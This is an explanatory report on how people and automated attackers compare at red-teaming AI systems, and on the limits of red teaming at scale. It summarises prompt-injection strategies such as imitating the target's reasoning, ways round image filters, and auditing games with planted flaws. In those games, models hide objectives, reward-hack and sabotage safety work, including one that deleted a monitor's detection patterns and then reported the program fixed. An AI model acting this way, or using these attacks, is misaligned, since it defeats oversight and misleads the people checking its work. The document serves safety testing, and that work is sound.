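Automated attackers have also become better at reusing what they learn. PAIR, one of the automated attacks that people outperformed in 2024, starts from scratch on every goal. In a prompt injection test on GPT-5 Nano, Wang and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded in 1% of cases, while PIMiner and the best attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in all of them. When the researchers removed PIMiner's library and its notes on the current target, its average success rate fell by 18 to 20 percentage points, depending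 on the attacker model.

Imitating the target's reasoning nearly always worked for GPT-Red on GPT-5.1. Human contestants also knew this trick and used it in 13,878 attempts. It was the most successful strategy that Dziemian and colleagues identified, but it worked only 4.3% of the time. The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because GPT-Red's attacks arrived in the user's own message, while the contestants hid theirs in other material and often targeted other models. Still, the gap suggests that the machines' advantage comes from being especially good at refining a known idea until it works on a particular target, rather than from secret tricks.

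Researchers have also changed how they count successes. Li and colleagues let up to three experts work on a goal and counted it if any of them succeeded. Nasr and colleagues credited the human participants with every scenario that any of them broke. OpenAI's 13% appears to be an average over individual attacks.

Applying OpenAI's later method of counting to the earlier contest reverses its result. In the figures that Nasr and colleagues publish for each model and defence, people's highest success rate per submission was 43.7%, and most rates were below 15%, while the search program broke 69% of the scenarios. By this measure, machines were already ahead in October 2025. The earlier method would have made people look much better in 2026, because as a crowd they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, compared with 76% for PIMiner.

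A company deciding whether to hire a tester needs to know how often one skilled person succeeds. The only direct evidence is from 2025, when one contestant scored 75% and the program scored 69%. None of the 2026 comparisons reports how the best individuals did against the machine. Machines have since improved so much that they would probably beat a skilled person at prompt injection, but too few people have been tested to say by how much.

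### Where people and machines haven't been compared

All the cases where machines beat humans involve prompt injection, mostly a narrow form in which the attacker plants one piece of text in one place and the agent takes a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues note that their contest left out attacks that build up over several turns.

For jailbreaks over a long conversation, the 2024 study is still the best direct comparison, although its automated attacks couldn't hold a conversation. The attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained in 2026 could. It did better against GPT-4.1 than people had done against CYGNET, but no people attacked GPT-4.1 in the 2026 study. A fairer comparison would give skilled people and a current attacker model the same target and the same number of messages.

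There is also no direct comparison of people and machines on attacks that use images. OpenAI does not report testing GPT-Red against people who can design a convincing receipt or scanned form. The contest included eight scenarios in which an agent reads a screen, but Wallace and colleagues describe their dataset of human attacks as based on function calls, so those scenarios may be missing from it.

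For the clinic, a line of text hidden in a referral letter is very close to what the contests tested, and an automated attacker would probably find a working version sooner than a hired tester would. The former partner's twenty-message chat with the assistant is closer to the 2024 experiment, in which people beat programs that could send only one message.

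## Who finds the failures that nobody had listed?

Suppose the clinic's assistant gives earlier appointments to patients who write fluent English. Nobody told it to, and no single reply breaks a rule. A patient who is offered a slot in three weeks can't know that someone else was offered one for the next day. An attacker model whose goal is to extract a named patient's appointment time could run for a month without reporting this difference in treatment.

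The unfair scheduling is a new kind of harm. Testers can also find a new way to cause a harm that was already on the list. For example, the clinic already knew that it had to keep appointment times secret, but the former partner might find that the assistant gives them to anyone who claims to be arranging the patient's transport.

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI distinguished an "issue", such as hate speech, from a specific example of it and from the attacks that produce the example. It credited people with helping to find all three, while expecting automation to produce more examples and attacks.

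### Why new harms are harder to automate

An automated attacker starts with a goal and a judge, and its search moves away from any harm that the judge doesn't recognise. It can still find new methods for causing a known harm, because the judge can check the result however strange the attack is, for example by checking whether the assistant gave out an appointment time.

Testers could give the program a very broad goal, such as finding anything the clinic would regret, and use a capable model as the judge. This can work, but the judge has to infer what the clinic would regret, often without the local facts. It will also flag many harmless oddities that someone has to read. If it scores one conversation at a time, it can't detect the unfair scheduling, which shows up only when someone compares many patients.

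### New methods for a known goal

The search program that competed with a crowd of contestants in October 2025 tried unusual encodings, misspellings, several languages, poems and text disguised as system logs. Its developers noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks, meaning one not already in the literature or on the internet. They describe this as an impression "at a glance", so they may have missed something.

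GPT-Red went further and found a type of attack that its developers hadn't taught it. The attack, text that imitates the target's own reasoning, was one of its strongest and was new to Wallace and colleagues when their model produced it. Another research group discovered it independently at around the same time, and contestants used it in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, so GPT-Red may not have been the first to find it.

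The difference may come partly from the opponents. The search program faced fixed defences, most of which could be beaten with familiar tricks, while GPT-Red's opponents kept learning to block whatever worked. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed opponent, the attacker did worse against unfamiliar opponents and was more likely to settle on a single style of attack. But GPT-Red was also built from a much stronger model than the search program was, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

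In all of this work, the attacker was given its goals. GPT-Red invented a new way to steal data because its training program had set data theft as a goal and could check whether the attack had succeeded.

### What outside experts found for OpenAI

When OpenAI wants to learn about new risks, it often gives outside testers open-ended instructions and lets them choose what to try. Testers found voice imitation in GPT-4o, which Ahmad and colleagues connect with risks such as fraud and impersonation. A judge that read only the transcript would have missed it, because the words could be polite.

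To turn the discovery into an automated test, OpenAI first had to decide what the model should do instead. It decided that the model should keep to its preset voices, then built tests that detect departures from them. The recordings also helped OpenAI test whether the model performed equally well for different speakers, because they contained many voices and accents.

The tests that OpenAI built from testers' DALL-E 3 prompts show where automation took over:

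1. Outside testers explored the system and found gaps, including images that could spread misinformation and images of self-harm.
2. OpenAI selected some of these areas and took the testers' prompts as seeds.
3. GPT-4 wrote many more prompts based on the seeds.
4. A GPT-4 classifier checked how the language model that writes DALL-E 3's instructions had handled each prompt. To pass, that model had to refuse a forbidden request or rewrite it sufficiently.

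The last two steps are unlikely to reveal a different gap, since every new prompt descends from one that a person wrote.

Red teamers sometimes discover an ability rather than a harmful reply. They found, for example, that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters and numbers. This led OpenAI to test whether one model could compress or encrypt a message that another could read.

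Testers also discovered new methods. Those testing an earlier DALL-E system got around its safeguards against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

These cases are good evidence that people can find harms nobody had listed, but weak evidence that machines can't. OpenAI chose which examples to publish, the examples date from 2024 or earlier, and no automated tester received the same open-ended instructions for the same models. A current model that could hear the recordings might well have noticed the change of voice.

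### Searching for a planted flaw

A controlled test needs a flaw that the researchers know about and the testers don't. Anthropic has used "auditing games" for this, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a game in which four human teams investigated a model with a secret objective. Three teams found the objective, which was a form of reward hacking (earning high scores in ways the designers didn't intend). With only four teams, the data are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

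In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported tests of an AI agent on the same task. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

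If each run had an independent 13% chance of being correct, four runs would include a correct answer 43% of the time. Combining many runs should therefore have produced a score above 42%, unless the runs shared the same mistakes or the combining step often failed to pick out the correct answer. These scores may also be too high, because the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it.

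Two studies from 2026 followed up with other models and flaws. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. The table puts their results beside those from 2025:

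| Study | Auditor | Access and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One agent | Chat, training data and internal activity | Found the objective in 13% of runs |
| Anthropic | Many agents, combined | The same | Found it 42% of the time |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Agent alone | About 2,100 conversations from about 700 written briefs | Exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | The same agent and one person | The same conversations, plus two hours of the person's time | Identified all 3, and cleared both harmless models |
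| Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent | Chat only, 25,000 tokens of its own writing, ten guesses | Correct in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent with the best extra tool | The same, plus the target's continuations of many varied texts | Correct in 58% of runs |

The percentages can't be compared between studies because the flaws differed too much. Treutlein and colleagues provide the only direct evidence of what a person adds, and it comes from one auditor who does this job in Anthropic's real audits. If he had tossed a coin for each of the five models, he would have labelled them all correctly about 3% of the time.

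### What the agents missed

In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, the agent's summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged sabotage, but its overall report left the sabotage out for two of the three saboteurs, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. In one conversation, for example, a model had to repair a crashing program that monitored other AI systems for misbehaviour. It deleted the patterns that the program searched for, then reported that the program was working again.

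All five models, including the harmless ones, behaved erratically, and a few clear cases of sabotage were easy to miss among thousands of conversations. The auditor found them by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour. A score for "bizarre" behaviour was especially useful. He had to recognise that one conversation mattered more than the average, but he didn't have to invent a better attack.

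This problem might be fairly easy to fix, for example by having a model reread the worst conversations before it writes the report. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would also have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. But nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The researchers expect subtle underperformance, which looks like honest mistakes, to be much harder to detect.

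Sheshadri and colleagues' agent often failed earlier, because it never saw the behaviour. One of their models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, but did much better with a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated different people. The agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

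A tester who always writes fluent English would miss the clinic's unfair scheduling in the same way. But the tool may not help there, because the planted favouritism came from training on conversations with Anthropic researchers, and the model reproduced traces of them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws planted by such narrow training may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own.

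At other times the agent saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent read summaries that described exactly this but mistook it for flattery.

Those summaries came from Petri, the tool that plays out written briefs. Its standard briefs mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, and they changed what the agent looked for:

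| | Without Petri's summaries | With Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All planted behaviours | 35.5% of runs | 30.9% of runs |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that didn't. In half of those runs, they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents without the summaries almost never raised self-preservation. A list of known concerns can thus help a tester find some failures while drawing attention away from others.

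The agent in this study was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current frontier model would probably do better. People also miss planted flaws. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with AI help fully identified 17% of the flaws planted in research projects and the best model identified 32%, but the difference could be due to chance.

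### How close is this to an unlisted harm?

Auditing games make the task easier than it is in practice. The auditors know there may be a flaw, and someone has already thought of it and can confirm a correct guess. At the clinic, nobody can tell a tester whether there is anything left to find. The games also look for odd tendencies in a model, while a harm may depend on the product and its users.

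*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) examines the gap between controlled and open-ended tests, using models with ten categories of hidden intention planted in them. It concludes that current methods don't reliably detect these intentions in open-world settings, even under favourable conditions.

Auditors can test only the situations they think of. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) try to overcome this limit in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train a small part of the model on examples of a suspected behaviour. This can reveal whether the model already has that behaviour, even if ordinary tests don't show it and the auditor can't guess what triggers it. The method worked on models with planted behaviours and also revealed some that had arisen naturally. But someone still has to suspect a behaviour before an auditor can train on examples of it, and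 Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit.

Another approach is to collect anything unexpected and decide later what matters. An agent in Anthropic's 2025 work held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for any concerning behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to review. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour elicited with automated techniques. This is strong evidence that machines can find surprises in large numbers. However, unexpected behaviour is only sometimes harmful, and the size of the catalogue doesn't show how many entries a company would want to fix.

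Real users' reactions can also reveal failures that nobody had listed. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a system in which AI judges look for conversations where the user's mood gets worse, then diagnose what went wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. The judges also found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed.

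This lets a machine look for failures without a list of harms, though most of the problems it diagnosed would have broken OpenAI's existing rules. It also works only once people are using the product, and only if the person harmed is in the conversation. If the clinic's assistant tells a patient's former partner about an appointment, the former partner leaves the chat satisfied and the method misses the harm to the patient.

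### How researchers measure variety

Researchers often use variety as a sign that an automated tester is exploring widely. One common measure is the average distance in meaning between attacks, as in Tava's experiments. Researchers often calculate it like this:

variety = average of 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), over all pairs of different attacks i and j

Here v is the list of numbers representing an attack's meaning, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Identical attacks therefore have a variety of 0, and the score rises as attacks differ more in meaning. In 2024, OpenAI also rewarded an attacker model for the distance between its attacks, because automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that didn't work.

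The other common measure counts categories:

coverage = categories with at least one successful attack / categories on the list

Researchers can also count the strategies people use. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) had 71 people test a model with and without AI assistance. With assistance, they used more distinct strategies and 16.5% of their attempts succeeded, up from 4.4%. About half of them had no success with or without it. The strategy count suggests that assistance broadened how people attacked, but it doesn't measure whether they found new kinds of harm.

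A set of attacks can score high on either measure and still miss many failures. Suppose an attacker model asks for the same patient's appointment in 20 languages, as a taxi driver, a pharmacist and a worried aunt. The attacks may be far apart in meaning, but they all expose the same harm. A coverage score doesn't fall when the attacks miss a category that isn't on the list. Caste, for example, was missing from the American list that Singapore's organisers started from.

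A more direct measure would count the confirmed findings that no existing rule covered. OpenAI's staff already sort findings this way when they decide whether a new policy is needed. This measure would be slower because people have to agree that each finding is a harm and that it is new.

The distance measure can even penalise the test that the clinic needs most. A tester could discover the unfair scheduling by sending two requests for the earliest available appointment, one in fluent English and one in broken English, and comparing the dates offered. The two messages mean the same thing, so the pair would score close to zero for variety.

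## What limits red teaming as it scales?

Suppose the company behind the clinic's booking assistant also sells it to other businesses. It wants to test the assistant in 20 settings and 30 languages, for 40 kinds of harm, with 5 patterns of conversation, which makes 120,000 combinations. The assistant's replies vary, so the company tries each combination ten times, for a total of 1.2 million conversations. An attacker model can hold all of them without human help. But if a judge flags 1%, people have 12,000 conversations to read. At three minutes each, that takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one full-time reviewer.

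One reviewer couldn't read all the flagged conversations, because they are in 30 languages. Each language has about 400, which would take a fluent reader 20 hours, so the company needs 600 hours of reading in total. If attacks become ten times cheaper and the company spends the saving on ten times as many tries, the reading grows to 6,000 hours.

### Building scenarios that make sense

A model can rewrite one scenario in 30 languages and 5 conversation patterns within minutes. It takes much longer to build a working copy of the product for each of the 20 settings and to decide what would count as a failure there. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI avoided some of this work by converting existing training tasks, but they still had to give each environment its own threat model.

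Multiplying lists also produces irrelevant tests. A dentist's booking assistant, for example, has little to do with election fraud and will probably steer any question about it back to appointments. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a bank's chatbot, whose attack success rate can mislead if the test questions have nothing to do with banking. If a third of the company's combinations are irrelevant and all of them fail, the overall success rate will be a third lower than the rate for relevant attacks, and the product will look safer than it is. Srivastava and colleagues suggest scoring relevant and irrelevant tests separately.

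People check the starting material even for much simpler tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry consortium's test in which every attack is a single message. Software screened candidate requests by trying them on several models, and people then reviewed whether each could be rewritten as a jailbreak. The finished benchmark has 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm.

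### Reviewing what comes back

The best figures on this bottleneck come from ordinary software. Anthropic publishes a running count of possible security flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source projects. Six outside firms check them by hand. The table sets the November figures beside those in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
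|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Not reviewed by them | 21,119 | 31,590 |
| Share of reviewed flaws that were real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The firms reviewed far more flaws in those five months than before, yet the number of unreviewed flaws grew by half. The comparison is rough because the November count may cover more models. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. More than nine in ten of the reviewed flaws were real, so false alarms aren't the main problem, but someone still has to reproduce each flaw, rate its severity and write a report. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings directly to the people who maintain the software, sometimes at their request, which leaves the checking to them.

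Reviewers of the booking assistant have a harder job, because they also have to agree on whether a reply is harmful.

Automation can help by sorting the findings. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes software that rated 10,453 findings from 220 runs of an AI agent system and passed only 243 to people. A similar reduction would cut the company's 600 hours to about 14. But nearly all the findings the software set aside came from one recurring defect, so a more varied collection would probably shrink much less. The method also depends on accurate severity ratings, because nobody reads the findings the software rates low. If it rates "I can't share details of her appointments" as a harmless refusal, the company won't learn of the leak.

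### Testing again after every change

A company has to retest its assistant whenever it edits the instructions, connects a new tool or switches models. Automation has made this much easier. OpenAI has used a series of increasingly strong attacker models on each production model since GPT-5.3. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

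A retest is harder to interpret when the failure is rare. If one combination fails 1% of the time, ten tries have only a 9.6% chance of exposing it. If the first round happened to catch it, a second round of ten would miss it about 90% of the time even if nobody had fixed anything. The company would need 299 clean tries to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. It could run that many for a few hundred important combinations, but hardly for all 120,000.

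Failure rates can also change between releases. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. A company that retested only when it switched models would miss these changes.

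### Test sets that wear out

Reusing the same prompts makes retests comparable, but developers may train on published prompts or learn to block the tricks in them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety filters, models that screen requests before they reach the main model. The best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones.

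The public set also had 600 harmless prompts, compared with 10 in the new set, and a filter gets harmless prompts right by letting them through. This explains only a small part of the gap, because even if Qwen3Guard got every harmless public prompt right, it must have caught about 83% of the harmful ones. A bigger concern is that the new prompts may have been harder, since many disguised a harmful request as business or research. They weren't equally hard for every filter, though, as Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points.

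Keeping prompts secret is a common remedy. Maple and colleagues withhold their attacks, partly so that developers can't tailor models to them. However, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that, among 60 benchmarks, private ones were about as saturated as public ones. The more saturated a benchmark is, the less well it separates the leading models. Age was the best predictor of saturation. Secrecy keeps the exact prompts out of training data, but developers can still prepare for the type of attack.

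The MLCommons results, which cover only known types of attack, may show this effect. Across eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks, but three of the models were safer under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model might do much worse against an unfamiliar type of jailbreak.

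An attacker model can write new prompts when the old ones stop being useful. But if the failure rate falls after the prompts change, the company can't tell whether the product improved or the attacks got weaker. To find out, it would have to keep the old version of the product and run the new prompts on both versions.

### Paying for the computation

For short chats, human review may already cost more than computation. Suppose reviewers earn $50 an hour and one conversation in a hundred takes them three minutes to read. Each review then costs $2.50, which adds 2.5 cents to the average conversation. If the company can generate and judge a conversation by computer for less than that, it will spend more on people than on computing. Long sessions with agents can cost far more to generate, because the tester also has to simulate tools and files.

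Training costs range from about $20 in queries for PIMiner to a very large training run for GPT-Red.

Testers also have to choose between many attempts by a cheap attacker model and fewer by a better one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the better choice from small samples. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, they were right 79% of the time.

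### Dreadnode's 674 attacks in three hours

In May 2026, Dreadnode staff claimed in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that an AI agent could cut red teaming from weeks to hours. An operator describes a goal in plain language. The agent then chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of rewriting a prompt, writes the code, runs it and rates the results. In the main case study, the agent tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 68 harmful goals. It carried out 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours. The headline success rate was 85%.

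But the study also labels 253 of the 674 attacks, or 37.5%, as refusals, so 85% can't have succeeded in the ordinary sense. The totals match exactly if "success" includes every attack that the judge scored at 0.3 or more out of 1:

| Judge's score | Attacks | Label | Part of the 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 421 | 401 jailbreaks and 20 partial successes | Yes |
| From 0.3 to just under 0.5 | 152 | Refusals | Yes |
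| Below 0.3 | 101 | Refusals | No |

On this reading, the rate of full jailbreaks was 59.5%. The study reports success rates of 96%, 100% and 100% for its three attack methods, which can't average 85%. Those rates may be the percentage of goals achieved rather than the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

Even the 59.5% is a poor measure of risk. The agent attacked each goal about ten times, so the 401 jailbreaks are repeated successes on at most 68 goals. They show that the model's own safeguards were weak, but the test included no product, users or outside safeguards. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged them. The severity ratings depend only on the type of goal and the judge's score, not on how many people a failure would affect or whether the reply gave anyone help they couldn't easily find elsewhere.

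The three-hour run also produced 573 findings to triage, 232 of them rated critical. At three minutes each, one person would need almost 29 hours to read them all. The tool lets people correct the judge's labels, but the study doesn't report how many labels anyone checked.

Nobody timed a team doing the same job by hand, so the study doesn't show that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours. The 68 goals came from datasets that Dreadnode had already prepared, so the three hours don't include the work of writing them. Dreadnode's staff acknowledge that the run was short because it used few methods and goals, and they say their own full assessments take days. The agent very likely saves operators a lot of coding, but the study doesn't measure how much, or how long it takes to get from the first instruction to a decision about the product.

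### From attack counts to risk

Srivastava and colleagues distinguish a threat, which is anything that could cause harm, from a risk, which also takes account of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A rough estimate for a product also needs its exposure, meaning how often people will try:

expected harm per year = people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

Red teaming mostly helps estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, rather than how many people will try it or how much harm it would do. Suppose the booking assistant can be made to swear 85% of the time, and 200 bored callers try this each year. It will swear at about 170 of them, all of whom wanted it to. Suppose a certain kind of message also makes it reveal a patient's appointments 2% of the time. If four former partners of patients try this each year, sending 50 messages each, each has about a 64%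 chance of success, and the company should expect two or three leaks a year. The swearing has a far higher attack success rate and causes many more incidents, but a single leak could help someone stalk a patient.

Jones and colleagues point out that searching for attacks can mislead. It can find failures too rare to ever happen in practice, and it can miss important ones by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck.

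A test that finds no failures also gives only limited assurance. If all 1.2 million conversations went well, the company could be 95% confident that the average failure rate was below about 2.5 in a million, assuming the judge missed nothing. But this would apply only to conversations like those in the test, in the same proportions. Each combination was tried just ten times, and ten tries without a failure are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 26% for that combination.

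### Estimating failures too rare to see

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a product that handles a million requests a day and fails once in a million will fail about once a day. Asking each question once can easily miss such failures. When Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them on a single try, and at least one harmful reply to 74.0% over 10,000 tries per request. False alarms by the judge that classified the replies could inflate the second figure, since one mistake in 10,000 replies is enough for a request to be counted. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain only part of the increase.

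Few testers can afford 10,000 tries per request, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in a sample. They estimate each request's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

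Here 1/n is the share of requests that score at least ψ, and a and b are the numbers that make the line fit best. Extending the line predicts how dangerous the worst request will be in a much larger set. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. It also assumes that attackers don't adapt, which is false of a former partner who learns from each refusal.

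Angell and colleagues make the failures more common, then correct for having done so. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version and collect replies from that version. The estimate is

failure rate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that reply, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. Suppose 200 of 500 replies are harmful, and the unsafe version was 4,000 times as likely to give each of them. The estimate is then 0.4 / 4,000, or 1 in 10,000. This matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The tester needs access to the model's internals, though, which rules out most closed models. Innocent rewording could also change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may say little about the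 next.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a failure using only the model's replies. The method generates random prompts by a fixed recipe, keeps those that come closest to causing the failure, creates variations of them and repeats. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and half of the final prompts cause the failure, the failure's estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. But the paper tested only for overlong and repetitive replies, which software can measure easily, and its prompts are strings of word fragments that a patient is very unlikely to type. It presents the results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often failures happen in use.

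Replaying real conversations comes closer to actual use. OpenAI has started doing this before releases, alongside red teaming, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, but Williams and colleagues calculate that it would have been about 2.5-fold if the test software had matched the live product perfectly. For that model, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. But among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay gave the better forecast for 8.

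Williams and colleagues suggest a way to catch very rare failures without replaying many millions of conversations, which is to include more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for the imbalance. But someone has to guess which conversations those are. If the clinic chose calls about somebody else's appointment, it would learn very little about rare failures in the calls it left out.

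## How is the work divided between people and machines?

Most organisations that red-team AI systems use both people and software. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it used manual, automated and mixed methods. Mixed methods differ in whether people or software start the work and which of them makes the final decision. These differences affect what testers find and what their job is like.

### Arrangements in use

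A person can find a weakness, and a model can then write variations of the prompt that exposed it. For example, if a receptionist found that a clinic's AI assistant reveals appointment times to anyone who claims to be arranging the patient's transport, a model could rewrite her message as if it came from a taxi driver, a neighbour or a care home, in 30 languages. OpenAI used a model to vary testers' DALL-E 3 prompts in this way. By late 2024, it had made reusing testers' prompts part of its procedure, including for its o1 models.

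People can also invent an attacker instead of writing the attack themselves. The tool in *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lets a tester describe an imaginary person, including their job, background and habits. A model then rewrites an existing prompt as that person might phrase it, and the tester refines the result. The receptionist could describe an overprotective mother, based on the many they have dealt with. Eleven industry practitioners tried the tool, and the model's suggestions encouraged them to explore attacks they wouldn't have thought of alone, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely.

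In Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software and its audit of planted saboteurs, a model searches first and people check what it finds. People therefore mostly see what the model has ranked highly.

In other cases, people define what counts as a failure and software applies the definition, as in OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-4o kept to its preset voices. The UK AI Security Institute's tests with Petri are similar, since a person writes the brief and models do the rest.

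OpenAI's 2024 attacker model needed even less human input. People named only the category of harm, and a GPT-4 model produced the goals. Moderation models and automatically generated rules for each goal determined whether an attack counted as a success. If the clinic named only "privacy", the GPT-4 model would have to infer that confirming someone is a patient is a breach.

People and machines can also attack separately, with researchers pooling the results afterwards. Nasr and colleagues did this by running a contest with 40 challenges alongside their automated attacks. Contestants submitted one attack at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use. Pooling helps only if people and machines succeed on different scenarios. In the 29 scenarios that both attacked, the automated attacks added no successes to the contestants' results, because the contestants had broken every scenario.

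### Does a combination beat either side alone?

None of the available studies tests people, a machine, and people working with a machine on the same targets, as a proper test would.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* compares how 71 students, most with no experience of red teaming, attacked a shopping assistant with and without AI help. Each session lasted 12 minutes, and about half the students had the help first. In the assisted session, one model proposed messages to send, another looked for failures in the conversation, and a third drafted a report.

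| Who wrote the attack | Session | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Without AI help | 11 of 248 (4.4%) |
| Student | With AI help | 17 of 132 (12.9%) |
| Model, with a student choosing what to send | With AI help | 34 of 178 (19.1%) |

This is good evidence that AI help makes beginners more successful, at least at attacking one fairly weak target, but it isn't evidence that the students improved on the model. The model's attacks worked more often than the students' own attacks in the same session, though the difference could be due to chance. Nobody tested the model without a student.

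Other evidence on adding a person is mixed. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit of saboteurs, two hours of an expert's time was decisive because he picked out the few revealing conversations among thousands. But people with AI help did no better than the best model at finding the flaws planted by Shenoy and colleagues. Crucible users who mixed manual and scripted work also did worse than those who used only scripts.

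An expert therefore seems most likely to help when a machine has produced thousands of results and someone has to recognise the few that matter.

### When people stop checking

The designers of the student experiment had planned to protect human judgement. They discussed how to divide the work with three practitioners in 15 sessions over four months, then decided for each task whether a model should do it, assist with it or not be used. Students alone would read the target's replies and choose what to do next. Models would help identify failures and write reports, but the student would make the final decision.

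In practice, the students mostly accepted what the models gave them. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word, and one student said of the assisted reports, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The model that looked for failures flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, although the study counted only 51 successful attacks. Students recorded the same type of failure as the model in 264 of the 275 flagged exchanges. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with help, compared with 14% without it.

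Students had little reason to question a draft during a 12-minute classroom exercise, and professionals might take more care. But if a clinic asks a busy receptionist to approve a model's verdicts, she could easily approve them without checking them.

Suggestions made before an attack had more varied effects. Of the 71 students, 33 sent only the model's messages, 21 sent only their own, and 17 mixed the two. Twenty-four said the suggestions helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, while six said they pulled their own ideas towards the same style.

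Four e-commerce practitioners later examined the results. They wanted to know what the students had tested and whether each attack could be repeated after a fix. They also wanted to evaluate the assisting models, which gives people another task.

### Should automation build skill or spare people the work?

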